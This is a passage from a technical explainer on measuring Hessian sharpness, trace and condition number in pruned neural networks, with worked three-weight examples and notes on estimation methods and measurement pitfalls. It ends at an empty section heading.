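# Hessian top eigenvalue, trace and condition number as measures of training stability in pruned neural networks

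## The loss Hessian, three numbers that summarise it, and pruning

The Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of its training loss with respect to its weights. It describes how the loss curves around the network's current weights. Pruning removes some of those weights, usually to make the network smaller and reduce the computation needed to run it. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989, used second derivatives to choose which weights to remove. Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, credit it with a theoretical link between the value of a weight and the curvature of the loss. Later work also examines how removing weights changes the curvature and whether the smaller network still trains steadily.

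### Loss, gradient and curvature

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using a vector w of adjustable numbers called weights. The training loss L(w) is the average, over the training examples, of a penalty for the difference between the network's output and the correct answer. The penalty is usually squared error for predicting quantities and cross-entropy for classification. The gradient ∇L is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, changing w to w − η∇L(w), where η is the learning rate. In practice, most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

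The gradient is the slope of the loss, and the Hessian H is the rate at which that slope changes. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. A small step δ changes the loss by about ∇L·δ + ½δᵀHδ, where the second term is the effect of curvature. Because H is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions u that H only scales, so Hu = λu. The eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along u. The loss bends upwards along u if λ is positive, bends downwards if λ is negative, and has no second-order curvature if λ is zero.

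For a model with 100 billion weights, H would have 10²² entries. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimated the distribution of H's eigenvalues for language models up to that size without writing out the matrix.

Three weights and two data points are enough to see how this works. Take a linear model whose predictions are Jw, where

J = [[1, 1, 0], [1, 0, 1]].

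The first prediction is w₁ + w₂ and the second is w₁ + w₃. The loss is ½‖Jw − y‖², half the sum of squared errors against the targets y. (Dividing by the number of examples would only rescale everything.) The gradient is Jᵀ(Jw − y), and the Hessian is

H = JᵀJ = [[2, 1, 1], [1, 1, 0], [1, 0, 1]].

The Hessian is the same at every w because the loss is quadratic. Its eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0. Moving along (2, 1, 1), the eigenvector for 3, raises both predictions. Moving along (0, 1, −1), the eigenvector for 1, raises one prediction and lowers the other. Moving along (1, −1, −1), the eigenvector for 0, changes neither prediction. From weights that fit the data perfectly, a step of length 0.1 along each of these directions raises the loss by 0.015, 0.005 and 0, respectively.

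### The three summaries

Nobody can take in millions of eigenvalues at once, so researchers boil the list down to a few numbers.

| Number | Definition | Plain question | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue, λmax, or sharpness | Curvature in the steepest-curving direction | How strongly does the loss curve at worst? | 3 |
| Trace | Sum of the eigenvalues, equal to the sum of H's diagonal entries | How much curvature is there in total? | 4 |
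| Condition number, κ | Largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, when all are positive | How unequal are the curvatures? | Undefined; the pseudo-condition number is 3 |

"Sharpness" is the standard name for λmax, and *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) uses the term this way. *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy* (2025) describes it as how steep the loss is in its most sensitive direction. This is slightly imprecise because the gradient measures steepness, and the gradient is zero at a minimum however large λmax is there.

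The trace is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it doesn't show how they are distributed. Ten thousand eigenvalues of 0.01 produce the same trace as a single eigenvalue of 100, and negative eigenvalues cancel positive ones.

The condition number needs the most care because it can be undefined. In the example, it would be 3 divided by 0. Zhao, Singh and Lucchi (2024), in *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks*, instead use the pseudo-condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest non-zero one, because gradient-based training effectively never moves in directions where the curvature is zero. This is exactly true for the three-weight model. Its gradient is always Jᵀ times a vector, and is therefore perpendicular to (1, −1, −1), so gradient descent leaves that component of the weights at its starting value. In a deep network,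 the small eigenvalues cluster near zero, so the ratio depends heavily on which of them count as non-zero, and some may be negative. Zhao and colleagues avoid the negative ones by working mainly with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is one part of the Hessian.

### The Gauss-Newton split, and why most eigenvalues are near zero

Consider one training example, a network with a single output f(w), and a penalty ℓ that depends on that output. Differentiating ℓ(f(w)) twice with the chain rule gives two terms:

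∇²ℓ = ℓ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′(f) ∇²f.

The average of the first term over all examples is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which contains only first derivatives of the network's output. For squared error and cross-entropy, ℓ″ is never negative, so this matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The average of the second term is a remainder, which can have eigenvalues of either sign. With several outputs, the formula has the same form, but the Jacobian J, a matrix of first derivatives, replaces ∇f. For squared loss over n examples, the Gauss-Newton matrix is then JᵀJ/n. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as JJᵀ/n, which is often much smaller, and Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026) use this fact in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*. In the running example, JJᵀ is [[2, 1], [1, 2]], whose eigenvalues are indeed 3 and 1.

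The remainder is zero in the running example, since the predictions are linear in w and ∇²f vanishes. For squared loss in general, ℓ′ is the prediction error, so the remainder shrinks as the network fits its data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian are essentially equal close to convergence. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) relies instead on the errors being uncorrelated with ∇²f, which allows individual errors to stay above zero. The approximation is good but not exact. Sagun and colleagues still found negative eigenvalues after training had stopped making progress, though these were much smaller in magnitude than the largest positive ones.

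In the same work, Sagun and colleagues found that most Hessian eigenvalues of a trained network form a bulk near zero, while a few large outliers stand apart from it. Many later studies have confirmed this pattern. To see what controls the outliers, they trained a small network with two hidden layers on artificial data drawn from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters, one per class. The number of eigenvalues above the visible gap matched the number of classes each time.

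They explain the bulk with a counting argument. With a single output, each example contributes one matrix of the form ∇f∇fᵀ, which has at most one non-zero eigenvalue. A network with M weights and N examples therefore has a Gauss-Newton matrix with at least M − N zero eigenvalues. The running example, with three weights and two data points, has one zero eigenvalue. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019) describes earlier work as finding that the outliers come from the Gauss-Newton part and most of the bulk's spread comes from the remainder.

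The counting argument only partly explains the bulk. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) points out that the bulk persists when examples far outnumber weights, where M − N is negative and the bound gives no information. A linear network shows how the way weights combine can produce this flatness even when data is plentiful. With 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 3 outputs, the network has 1,300 weights, but everything it can compute amounts to a 3 × 10 matrix. Its weights can therefore change its outputs in at most 30 independent ways, so at most 30 eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix can be non-zero, even with a million examples.

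Arjevani proposes a more general cause. A small change to the set-up, such as dropping some bias terms, can give a nearby reference network whose Hessian has exact symmetries. Because of these symmetries, many eigenvalues fall into groups of equal value, including a large group at zero. Returning to the original network breaks the symmetry, and the groups spread out into the clusters and outliers that experimenters see. In a problem with k classes, one eigenvalue repeated k − 1 times splits into k − 1 separate outliers, which would explain the match with the number of classes. Arjevani analyses three-layer networks in detail but only briefly sketches the analysis for larger architectures.

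Large eigenvalues can also arise without class structure. In a regression problem with one output, Arjevani finds outliers whose number grows with the number of inputs. *Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Hessian of a deep linear network trained on perfectly balanced data still has two groups of non-zero eigenvalues, with the upper group larger by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of layers. Simulations with two to seven layers closely matched this prediction. So a gap in the spectrum does not require unbalanced data, although unbalanced data can also produce one.

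Pruning removes individual weights, but an eigenvector of the Hessian usually mixes many of them, so pruning is not the same as trimming off the flat directions. The flat direction in the running example, (1, −1, −1), involves all three weights equally. There is some relation between weight size and curvature in real networks, since Fernandez and colleagues found that the directions of largest curvature lie among the largest weights far more often than chance would predict. But this is only a tendency, so we can't infer from it what happens when a particular set of small weights is removed.

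### Pruning, retraining and rewinding

*Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) describes the standard procedure, which is to train the network to completion, prune it, then retrain the remaining weights to recover the lost accuracy. The mask m is a vector of the same length as w, with a 1 for each weight that is kept and a 0 for each weight that is removed. The pruned network has weights m ⊙ w, where ⊙ is the entry-by-entry product. In the running example, the mask (1, 1, 0) removes w₃.

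Sparsity is the fraction of weights removed, here one third. Fernandez and colleagues, however, measure a mask's sparsity by the fraction of weights it keeps, so readers have to check which convention a paper follows. Some papers report a compression ratio instead. A network with 5% of its weights left has a sparsity of 95% and a compression ratio of 20.

Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, either across the whole network or layer by layer. It is unstructured when it picks weights one at a time and structured when it removes whole neurons or filters. The timing of the cut varies as well:

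- **Pruning at initialisation** removes weights before any training, so the network is sparse from its first step.
- **One-shot pruning** reaches the target sparsity in a single cut, normally after training and with retraining afterwards. Work on large language models often uses the term for a single cut with no retraining at all, as *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) does.
- **Iterative magnitude pruning (IMP)** repeats the cycle of training, removing the smallest weights and retraining. A common choice is to remove 20% of the remaining weights per round. Eight rounds leave 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of the original weights.

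Researchers disagree on whether iterative pruning is worth the extra computation. Saleem, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, describe it as always the better method. Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot vs. Iterative*, compared the two methods systematically and found that one-shot pruning did better at low sparsity and iterative pruning did better at high sparsity.

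There are also several ways to retrain a pruned network. Fine-tuning continues from the final trained weights at a small fixed learning rate, often the last one of the original schedule. Weight rewinding resets both the kept weights and the learning-rate schedule to an earlier point in training, while learning-rate rewinding keeps the final weights and resets only the schedule.

Weight rewinding came out of work on the lottery ticket hypothesis. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) describes this as the hypothesis that a randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone from its original starting weights. IMP is the usual way to look for such subnetworks. In larger networks, it finds them reliably only when it rewinds the kept weights to their values from early in training rather than to their initial values.

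Renda and colleagues found that both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning, and that learning-rate rewinding matched or beat weight rewinding. A replication, *Reproducibility Study* (2021), confirmed the general conclusion but found that learning-rate rewinding did badly on a larger network.

The choice between fine-tuning and rewinding the learning rate matters for stability because plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss is stable only while the top Hessian eigenvalue, λmax, is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Renda and colleagues trained ResNet-56, an image classifier, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and ended at 0.001. Fine-tuning uses the final rate, so rewinding the schedule to its beginning means that retraining starts at a rate 100 times higher, which lowers 2/η from 2,000 to 20.

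The timing of a curvature measurement also matters. The curvature can be measured just after pruning, before the kept weights have adjusted; during training of the sparse network, when the three numbers can change from step to step; or at the end of retraining, when the network has settled at new weights. Saleem and colleagues use separate symbols for the network just after pruning and the solution that retraining reaches from there, a distinction worth keeping because the two have the same mask but different weights. In each case the relevant matrix is the masked Hessian, which is restricted to the kept weights and evaluated at the pruned network's current weights. IMP goes through all three stages in each round.

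### Three meanings of "stability"

"Stability" has at least three meanings in work on pruning, and a network can be stable in one sense and unstable in another.

In optimisation, training is stable when its steps do not diverge. The limit 2/η refers to this sense of stability, which is the main subject here. On a quadratic loss, the weights diverge when training crosses the limit. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that training in deep networks often crosses it without diverging.

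*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) defines stability differently, as whether runs that see the data in different orders end up in the same basin of the loss. They copy a network, train the two copies with different random data orders, and measure the error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. They call the network stable if the highest error on this line is less than two percentage points above the average of the endpoints. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, passes this test when copied about 3% of the way through training or later. If it is copied earlier, both runs can train successfully without diverging, yet the network is unstable in this sense because the error between them can rise to the level of random guessing. The test is useful for pruning because the sparsest subnetworks from iterative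 magnitude pruning (IMP) reached full accuracy only when they passed it.

*The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues, 2019) defines stability as the fraction of test accuracy a network keeps immediately after pruning. A network that falls from 80% to 60% accuracy has a stability of 0.75. Across the paper's experiments, less stable pruning tended to go with higher final accuracy. The correlation between stability and final accuracy was −0.73 for one image classifier, VGG11, and −0.43 for another, ResNet18. However, where pruning was already very disruptive, making it more so lowered final accuracy. Some of the sharpest drops came from removing the largest weights, and the networks recovered from them within a few epochs (passes through the training data).

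## Computing the three numbers without forming the Hessian

ResNet-18, a medium-sized image classifier, has about 11.7 million weights. Its Hessian would have about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ entries and take up roughly 550 terabytes at four bytes each. Finding all the eigenvalues would take a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of weights. Storing the Hessian and computing its eigenvalues directly is therefore practical only for tiny networks. Fernandez and colleagues did this for a digit classifier with 7,030 weights, whose Hessian fits in about 200 megabytes. For larger networks, researchers multiply the Hessian by chosen vectors and work out the three numbers from the products, without forming the matrix itself.

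### Hessian-vector products

For a fixed vector v, ∇L·v is a single number, the slope of the loss along v. Differentiating that number with respect to the weights gives

Hv = ∇(∇L · v).

To compute Hv, a program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and applies automatic differentiation again to the result. In the running example with v = (0, 1, 0), ∇L·v is the second entry of the gradient, w₁ + w₂ − y₁. Its derivatives with respect to the three weights are 1, 1 and 0, so Hv = (1, 1, 0). This is the second column of H, computed without the other two.

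Pearlmutter's trick, named after the author of a 1994 paper, computes the product of the Hessian and a vector without forming the Hessian. One product takes about as much computation as a few ordinary gradient calculations, and its time and memory grow in proportion to the number of weights rather than to the square of that number. For ResNet-18, the result is a vector of 11.7 million numbers, or about 47 megabytes. Each product requires a pass through every example in the measurement set, so the total computation depends mainly on the number of products and the number of examples.

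### Applying the mask

Let M be the diagonal matrix with the mask m on its diagonal. For a pruned network, the right product is M H M v, with H evaluated at the pruned weights m ⊙ w. In code, this means zeroing the entries of v for removed weights, computing the Hessian-vector product, and zeroing the same entries of the result.

Without the mask, the calculation describes a network whose removed weights can still change. These weights are zero, but the loss usually still has curvature along them. In the running example, the mask (1, 1, 0) reduces the Hessian to [[2, 1], [1, 1]].

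| | With the mask | Without the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2.62 | 3 |
| Trace | 3 | 4 |
| Condition number | 6.85 | 3 (pseudo-condition number) |

Leaving out the pruning mask can make λmax too large but not too small, because deleting rows and the matching columns of a symmetric matrix cannot raise its largest eigenvalue. The trace can be wrong in either direction, because the diagonal entries for the removed weights can be positive or negative.

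If a program prunes by multiplying each weight by its mask entry whenever the network runs, the chain rule inserts both copies of the mask M automatically. If it only overwrites the removed weights with zeros, automatic differentiation treats them like any other weights, so the user has to add the mask by hand.

At 95% sparsity, at least 95% of the eigenvalues of the full-size matrix M H M are zero because of the mask. These zeros are not flat directions of the pruned network, so they have to be dropped before calculating a condition number or plotting a spectrum.

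### Power iteration and Lanczos

The simplest way to find λmax is power iteration:

1. Choose a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute Hv and record the estimate vᵀHv.
3. Replace v with Hv divided by its length.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate settles.

Starting from (0, 1, 0), the running example goes as follows, with v shown before scaling.

| Product | Direction of v | Estimate of λmax |
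|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 2.5 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 2.93 |
| 4 | (9, 5, 4) | 2.99 |

The direction approaches (2, 1, 1), the eigenvector for the eigenvalue 3, because multiplying by H scales the part of v along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue. The part along the top eigenvector triples each time, while the part along the second stays the same size.

In general, the unwanted part shrinks relative to the wanted part by a factor of |λ₂/λ₁| per step, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the largest and second-largest eigenvalues in absolute value. The error in the eigenvalue estimate shrinks by the square of that factor, which is 1/9 here. If the ratio were 0.99, cutting the error tenfold would take about 115 steps. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, warn that iterative methods can need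 hundreds of steps and sometimes don't converge.

Power iteration also fails to find λmax when the eigenvalue largest in magnitude is negative. On a matrix with eigenvalues 3 and −5, it converges to −5. The estimate vᵀHv keeps the minus sign, but some papers, such as *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025), use the length of Hv, which would give 5. Running the method again on H + 5I, where I is the identity matrix, recovers λmax. The eigenvalues become 8 and 0, so power iteration finds 8, and subtracting 5 gives the correct value of 3. The risk of this error is greatest far from a minimum, for example just after heavy pruning, but it can also arise in trained networks. Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues in a language model with 120 billion weights.

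Like power iteration, the Lanczos method needs only Hessian-vector products, but it combines information from all the vectors it computes, while power iteration keeps only the latest. It starts with a unit vector q₁ and computes Hq₁. It then subtracts the part of the result that lies along q₁ and scales the remainder to length 1 to get q₂. Later steps repeat this process, making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Each step adds the curvature qⱼᵀHqⱼ to the diagonal of a small matrix T and places the length of the remainder, before scaling, beside it. The eigenvalues of T approximate the extreme eigenvalues of H at both the positive and negative ends, so the method can estimate λmax even when a negative eigenvalue is larger in magnitude.

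Starting from (0, 1, 0), two products give T = [[1, 1], [1, 2]], whose largest eigenvalue is 2.62, compared with 2.5 from power iteration. The value 2.62 matches the masked value above because the first two vectors happen to span w₁ and w₂. A third product gives the eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0 exactly, while power iteration gives 2.93 for the largest.

Rounding errors gradually make the vectors lose their orthogonality, and T then has duplicates of eigenvalues already found, known as ghosts. The usual remedy is to re-orthogonalise, subtracting from each new vector its components along all the earlier ones. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) gives this version as an algorithm, and Wang and Roberts (2024), in *Can Stability Be Detrimental?*, use another form of re-orthogonalisation.

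Computing many eigenvectors with Lanczos takes a lot of memory because the program has to keep every vector. Fernandez and colleagues estimate that 1,000 eigenvectors for a ResNet-18 take about 50 gigabytes. The computation is also slow because each product depends on the one before. They used sketching instead, which multiplies H by many random vectors and extracts the top eigenvectors from the results. These products are independent, so they can run in parallel. Sketching is worth doing when a study needs hundreds of eigenvectors, but Lanczos is simpler for λmax alone.

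### The trace from random vectors

Reading off the diagonal entries of H one at a time to get the trace would take one product per weight. Hutchinson's estimator gets an approximate answer from a few products. It fills v with random entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and computes

vᵀHv = Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ.

The first sum is the trace, because vᵢ² is always 1. The second sum averages to zero, because vᵢvⱼ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. In the running example, the formula becomes 4 + 2v₁v₂ + 2v₁v₃, which equals 0, 4 or 8 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The mean is 4, the true trace, and the variance is 8.

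The variance of one such estimate is 4 Σᵢ<ⱼ Hᵢⱼ², so only the off-diagonal entries cause error. Averaging s independent estimates divides the variance by s. To reduce the typical error in the example to 10% of the trace, or 0.4, we need 8/s = 0.4² = 0.16, so s = 50.

Large networks often need fewer samples than this three-weight model. If H has no negative eigenvalues, the variance is at most 2λmax times the trace, so a typical relative error of ε takes at most

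s = 2λmax / (ε² × trace)

samples. When the trace is 50 times λmax, four samples are enough for a 10% error. But if large negative eigenvalues nearly cancel the positive ones, the trace is close to zero and even a small absolute error is a large relative one. It is therefore a good idea to report the spread across samples along with the average.

Some descriptions of the method, including the one in *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), draw the vector's entries from a normal distribution instead. The average is still correct, but the variance is higher, at 20 instead of 8 in the running example. For a pruned network, the random vector needs entries only for the kept weights.

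### Why the condition number is much harder

The condition number needs the smallest non-zero eigenvalue as well as the largest, and the methods above are bad at finding it. Lanczos converges fastest at the two ends of the spectrum, but the smallest non-zero eigenvalue usually lies inside the bulk, next to exact zeros and sometimes between positive and negative values.

A program also has to decide which eigenvalues count as zero, and this choice can change the pseudo-condition number of the same network. Suppose the eigenvalues are 10, 1, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶. Ignoring everything below 10⁻² gives a pseudo-condition number of 10. Lowering the cut-off to 10⁻⁵ gives 10,000, and lowering it to 10⁻⁷ gives 10 million.

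Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, keep eigenvalues that are at least 10⁻⁶ times the largest. They prefer a relative cut-off because an absolute one would depend on the scale of the network's outputs. They don't use the cut-off to calculate condition numbers, which it would limit to at most a million. In their digit classifiers, all 12,000 eigenvalues they computed were above the cut-off, so the computation did not reach the bottom of the spectrum.

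Numerical noise also limits how small an eigenvalue can be measured reliably. If errors in the products disturb H by one part in 100,000 and λmax is 100, each eigenvalue can shift by up to 0.001. That hardly matters for λmax, but it is ten times an eigenvalue of 0.0001.

The smallest eigenvalue is also very sensitive to the choice of data. In the running example, adding a third data point whose prediction is w₁ + w₂ + 0.01w₃, almost the same as the first, raises the largest eigenvalue from 3 to about 4.7 and the trace from 4 to about 6. The condition number rises from 3 to about 280,000, because moving the weights in one direction now changes only the tiny difference between two nearly identical predictions. Real image collections contain many similar pictures, so a condition number computed on 1,000 images may be very different from one computed on 10,000.

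The most reliable approach is to compute all the eigenvalues of a small problem. For squared loss, the smaller matrix JJᵀ/n, which has one row for each output of each example, can replace the Gauss-Newton matrix. With 1,000 images and 10 classes, that is a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix of about 400 megabytes. The work needed for a full decomposition still grows with the cube of the matrix size, so ten times as many images would require about 1,000 times as much.

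Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, to study networks pruned at initialisation. Training took about one hour per set-up, while computing the condition number took about eight hours for each pruning rate of each network. This helps explain why pruning papers report λmax and the trace far more often than the condition number.

### Estimating the whole spectrum

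Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates how the eigenvalues of H are distributed without finding each one. It runs Lanczos from a random starting vector, computes the eigenvalues of the small matrix T, and assigns each a weight equal to the square of the first entry of the matching eigenvector of T. The weights add up to 1 and approximate how much of the starting vector lies in each part of the spectrum. Averaging over several random starts approximates the share of H's eigenvalues in each part.

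In the running example, starting at (0, 1, 0) gives weights of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 to the eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, when each should have a weight of 1/3. Averaging the weights from one start along each of the three coordinate axes gives exactly 1/3 for each eigenvalue.

The result is a set of spikes, which researchers blur into a smooth curve. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) does this by replacing each eigenvalue with a narrow bell curve. The smooth curve shows the bulk and the outliers well, but it helps little with the condition number because the blurring merges the smallest non-zero eigenvalues with the exact zeros.

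The number of Lanczos steps limits the detail in the estimated spectrum. Ten steps give only ten spikes per starting vector, even for a network with billions of weights. More steps and more starting vectors improve the estimate, but each step takes one Hessian-vector product, so running 100 steps from each of 10 starting vectors takes 1,000.

*Stochastic trace estimation for parameter-dependent matrices applied to spectral density approximation* (2025) uses polynomials instead of Lanczos. It shows spectra at several stages of training, but only for a network with 6,782 weights.

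### Choices that change the answer

Two careful researchers can measure the same network and get different numbers, because "the Hessian" leaves several choices open.

The number of examples used to compute the Hessian affects the results. If the loss in the running example is averaged over the two data points, H is half its earlier value and has eigenvalues 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Using only one of the points gives a matrix with a single non-zero eigenvalue of 2. The trace is 2 either way, but λmax rises from 1.5 to 2 and the pseudo-condition number falls from 3 to 1. Averaged over random subsets, the trace matches its full-data value, but λmax is never too low and is usually too high.

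How much this matters depends on the network. Granziol and Juarev used 30 times as much data for a language model with 160 million weights, and the spectrum hardly changed. The same may hold for similar models, but a small classifier measured on 500 images still needs to be checked.

The examples also have to stay the same throughout a calculation, because Lanczos and power iteration assume that every product uses the same matrix. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) chooses its batches once, with a fixed random seed, and reuses them for every model. Randomly cropping and flipping images also changes the matrix between products. Fernandez and colleagues avoided this on two datasets by measuring the Hessian on test images, which they didn't randomly alter.

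Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance. In training mode, these statistics come from the current batch, so the loss on one image depends on the other images in the batch. In evaluation mode, the network uses averages stored during training. The two modes define different functions with different Hessians. The training-mode function is closer to the one the optimiser works on. Evaluation mode needs care just after pruning, because the stored averages were computed before the weights were removed.

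Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, can greatly increase the trace because adding (γ/2)‖w‖² to the loss adds γ to every eigenvalue. A common setting, γ = 0.0005, barely changes λmax but adds about 5,800 to the trace of a ResNet-18. With 95% of the weights removed, it adds only about 290. A study that includes weight decay could therefore report a large drop in the trace after pruning even if the curvature of the data loss had not changed. The penalty also turns zero eigenvalues into γ, so the condition number becomes finite but mostly reflects the choice of γ.

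ReLU, a common activation function, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, but automatic differentiation gives a second derivative of zero on both sides and so misses the jump. A method that compares gradients at two nearby points can detect it. For a single ReLU, comparing the slopes 0.001 on either side of the kink gives a curvature of 1/0.002 = 500. A full network averages over many such kinks, but the two methods still measure slightly different things. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) reports both point-by-point and finite-step versions of λmax and the trace, all adjusted for the size of the weights.

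Many papers replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix or the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher matrix averages the outer products of the gradients of the network's log-probability for a label. Its trace is the average squared length of these gradients, so computing it requires no second derivatives.

Di Carlo and colleagues estimate the trace from the Fisher matrix, which is close to the Hessian when the network is at a minimum and its probabilities are well calibrated. Away from a minimum, the two can differ. They found a small dip in λmax computed from the Hessian that did not appear in the Fisher estimates, and they attribute the dip to measuring where the gradient was not zero. A network that has just lost half its weights is usually much further from a minimum, so using the Fisher matrix for it is riskier.

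Some studies save computation by treating each layer separately, which ignores the curvature between layers. Granziol and Juarev tested this on a language model with 600 million weights by multiplying random vectors by the full Hessian and by the layer-by-layer version, then comparing the results. The average relative error was 94%. The layer-by-layer version never overestimates λmax, because no single layer's block can have a larger top eigenvalue than the full matrix.

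### Settings in pruning studies

These choices vary widely among recent papers on pruning.

| Study | Networks and data | Quantity | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Small image classifiers; 1,000 images | Pseudo-condition number of the Gauss-Newton matrix | Full set of eigenvalues |
| Fernandez and colleagues | 7,030 to 11.7 million weights; 500 to 5,000 images | Up to 1,500 top eigenvectors of the Hessian | Sketching; exact for the smallest network |
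| Matveev and colleagues | Digit classifiers with 26,506 to 152,970 weights; 10,000 images | 12,000 top eigenvectors of JᵀJ/n | Lanczos with full re-orthogonalisation |

Fernandez and colleagues compared masks with eigenvectors but never removed any weights, so their Hessians are those of dense networks. Matveev and colleagues measure how far a network's outputs move from those of the trained network, rather than how far its loss rises. For squared loss on the training data, this gives exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix. But they trained their digit classifiers with cross-entropy, for which the matrix leaves out the ℓ″ factor and its eigenvalues are not those of the training loss. The 12,000 eigenvectors did not fit in memory at once, so they computed them in groups of 1,000, removing the directions already found before starting the next group. Their digit experiments took about 150 GPU-hours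 in total.

A paper may measure curvature with respect to something other than the weights. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) prunes networks that must withstand adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the input designed to cause mistakes. It gives each weight an importance score, adjusts the scores to decide which weights to keep, and aims to reduce the sharpness of the loss as a function of these scores. A λmax measured with respect to the scores cannot be compared with the limit 2/η for training the weights.

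### Software and language models

The best-known software is PyHessian (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), which computes the top eigenvalues, the trace and the spectrum of the Hessian. The user supplies the network, the loss function and the data in a few lines of code. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* still cites it for power iteration and Hutchinson's estimator. With a pruned network, the user has to check that the forward pass applies the mask, for the reasons above.

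Large language models cause further difficulties. Kalra and colleagues point out that fast attention routines such as FlashAttention typically lack the second derivatives that Pearlmutter's trick needs. Granziol and Juarev get around this with finite differences, which need only ordinary gradients:

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)] / 2ε.

Each product takes two gradient calculations, and the method works when the model's weights are spread over many processors. If the step size ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, but if it is too small, the two gradients are so close that rounding errors dominate their difference.

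Their theory suggests an ε between 0.001 and 0.01 for standard 32-bit arithmetic. When they tried different values on the model with 160 million weights, clear outliers appeared only between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.01 and at 0.00001, the outliers vanished and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. A bad ε can therefore produce a believable but wrong spectrum, and the theory was not precise enough to prevent this. It is safer to try several values and check that the result stays the same.

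Measurements of the largest models are still coarse. *HessFormer* (2025) estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-weight model but was limited to 10 Lanczos steps, because ghost eigenvalues appeared beyond that. Granziol and Juarev also used 10 steps for their 120-billion-weight model, without re-orthogonalisation and with text sequences of only 64 tokens (words or parts of words). They saw no obvious signs of numerical error, but 10 steps can show only the broad outline of such a spectrum.

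Measuring a quantity related to λmax takes less compute than finding its exact value. Kalra and colleagues use critical sharpness, defined as 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would raise the loss. To find η_c, they take the optimiser's next update and double or halve the learning rate until they have one value that lowers the loss and one that raises it, then repeatedly halve the gap between them. This usually takes five or six runs of the network and no gradient calculations. They applied the method to models with up to 7 billion weights.

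Critical sharpness measures the curvature along the update, which may not be the direction of greatest curvature. In the running example, if only the first prediction is wrong, the gradient points along (1, 1, 0) and the critical sharpness is 2.5, although λmax is 3. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness cannot exceed λmax, but it can be much lower. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier work in which the critical learning rate reached 40/λmax, which corresponds to a critical sharpness of λmax/20.

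*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimates sharpness from how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. The estimate closely followed the true λmax throughout the training of one language model with 14 million weights. This is encouraging, but the method is mainly used on models with billions of weights, where nobody has made the same comparison.

Neither shortcut is well tested on pruned networks. Critical sharpness has a practical advantage for them, though. If the optimiser leaves the removed weights at zero, its updates already change only the remaining weights, so the measurement needs no further correction.

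## The largest eigenvalue and the limit on the learning rate

Of the three measures, λmax is the most directly linked to whether training diverges. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges when λmax exceeds 2/η. In neural networks, λmax often rises to this limit during training and then stays there, which affects how we should interpret a value measured in a pruned network.

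### Where the limit comes from

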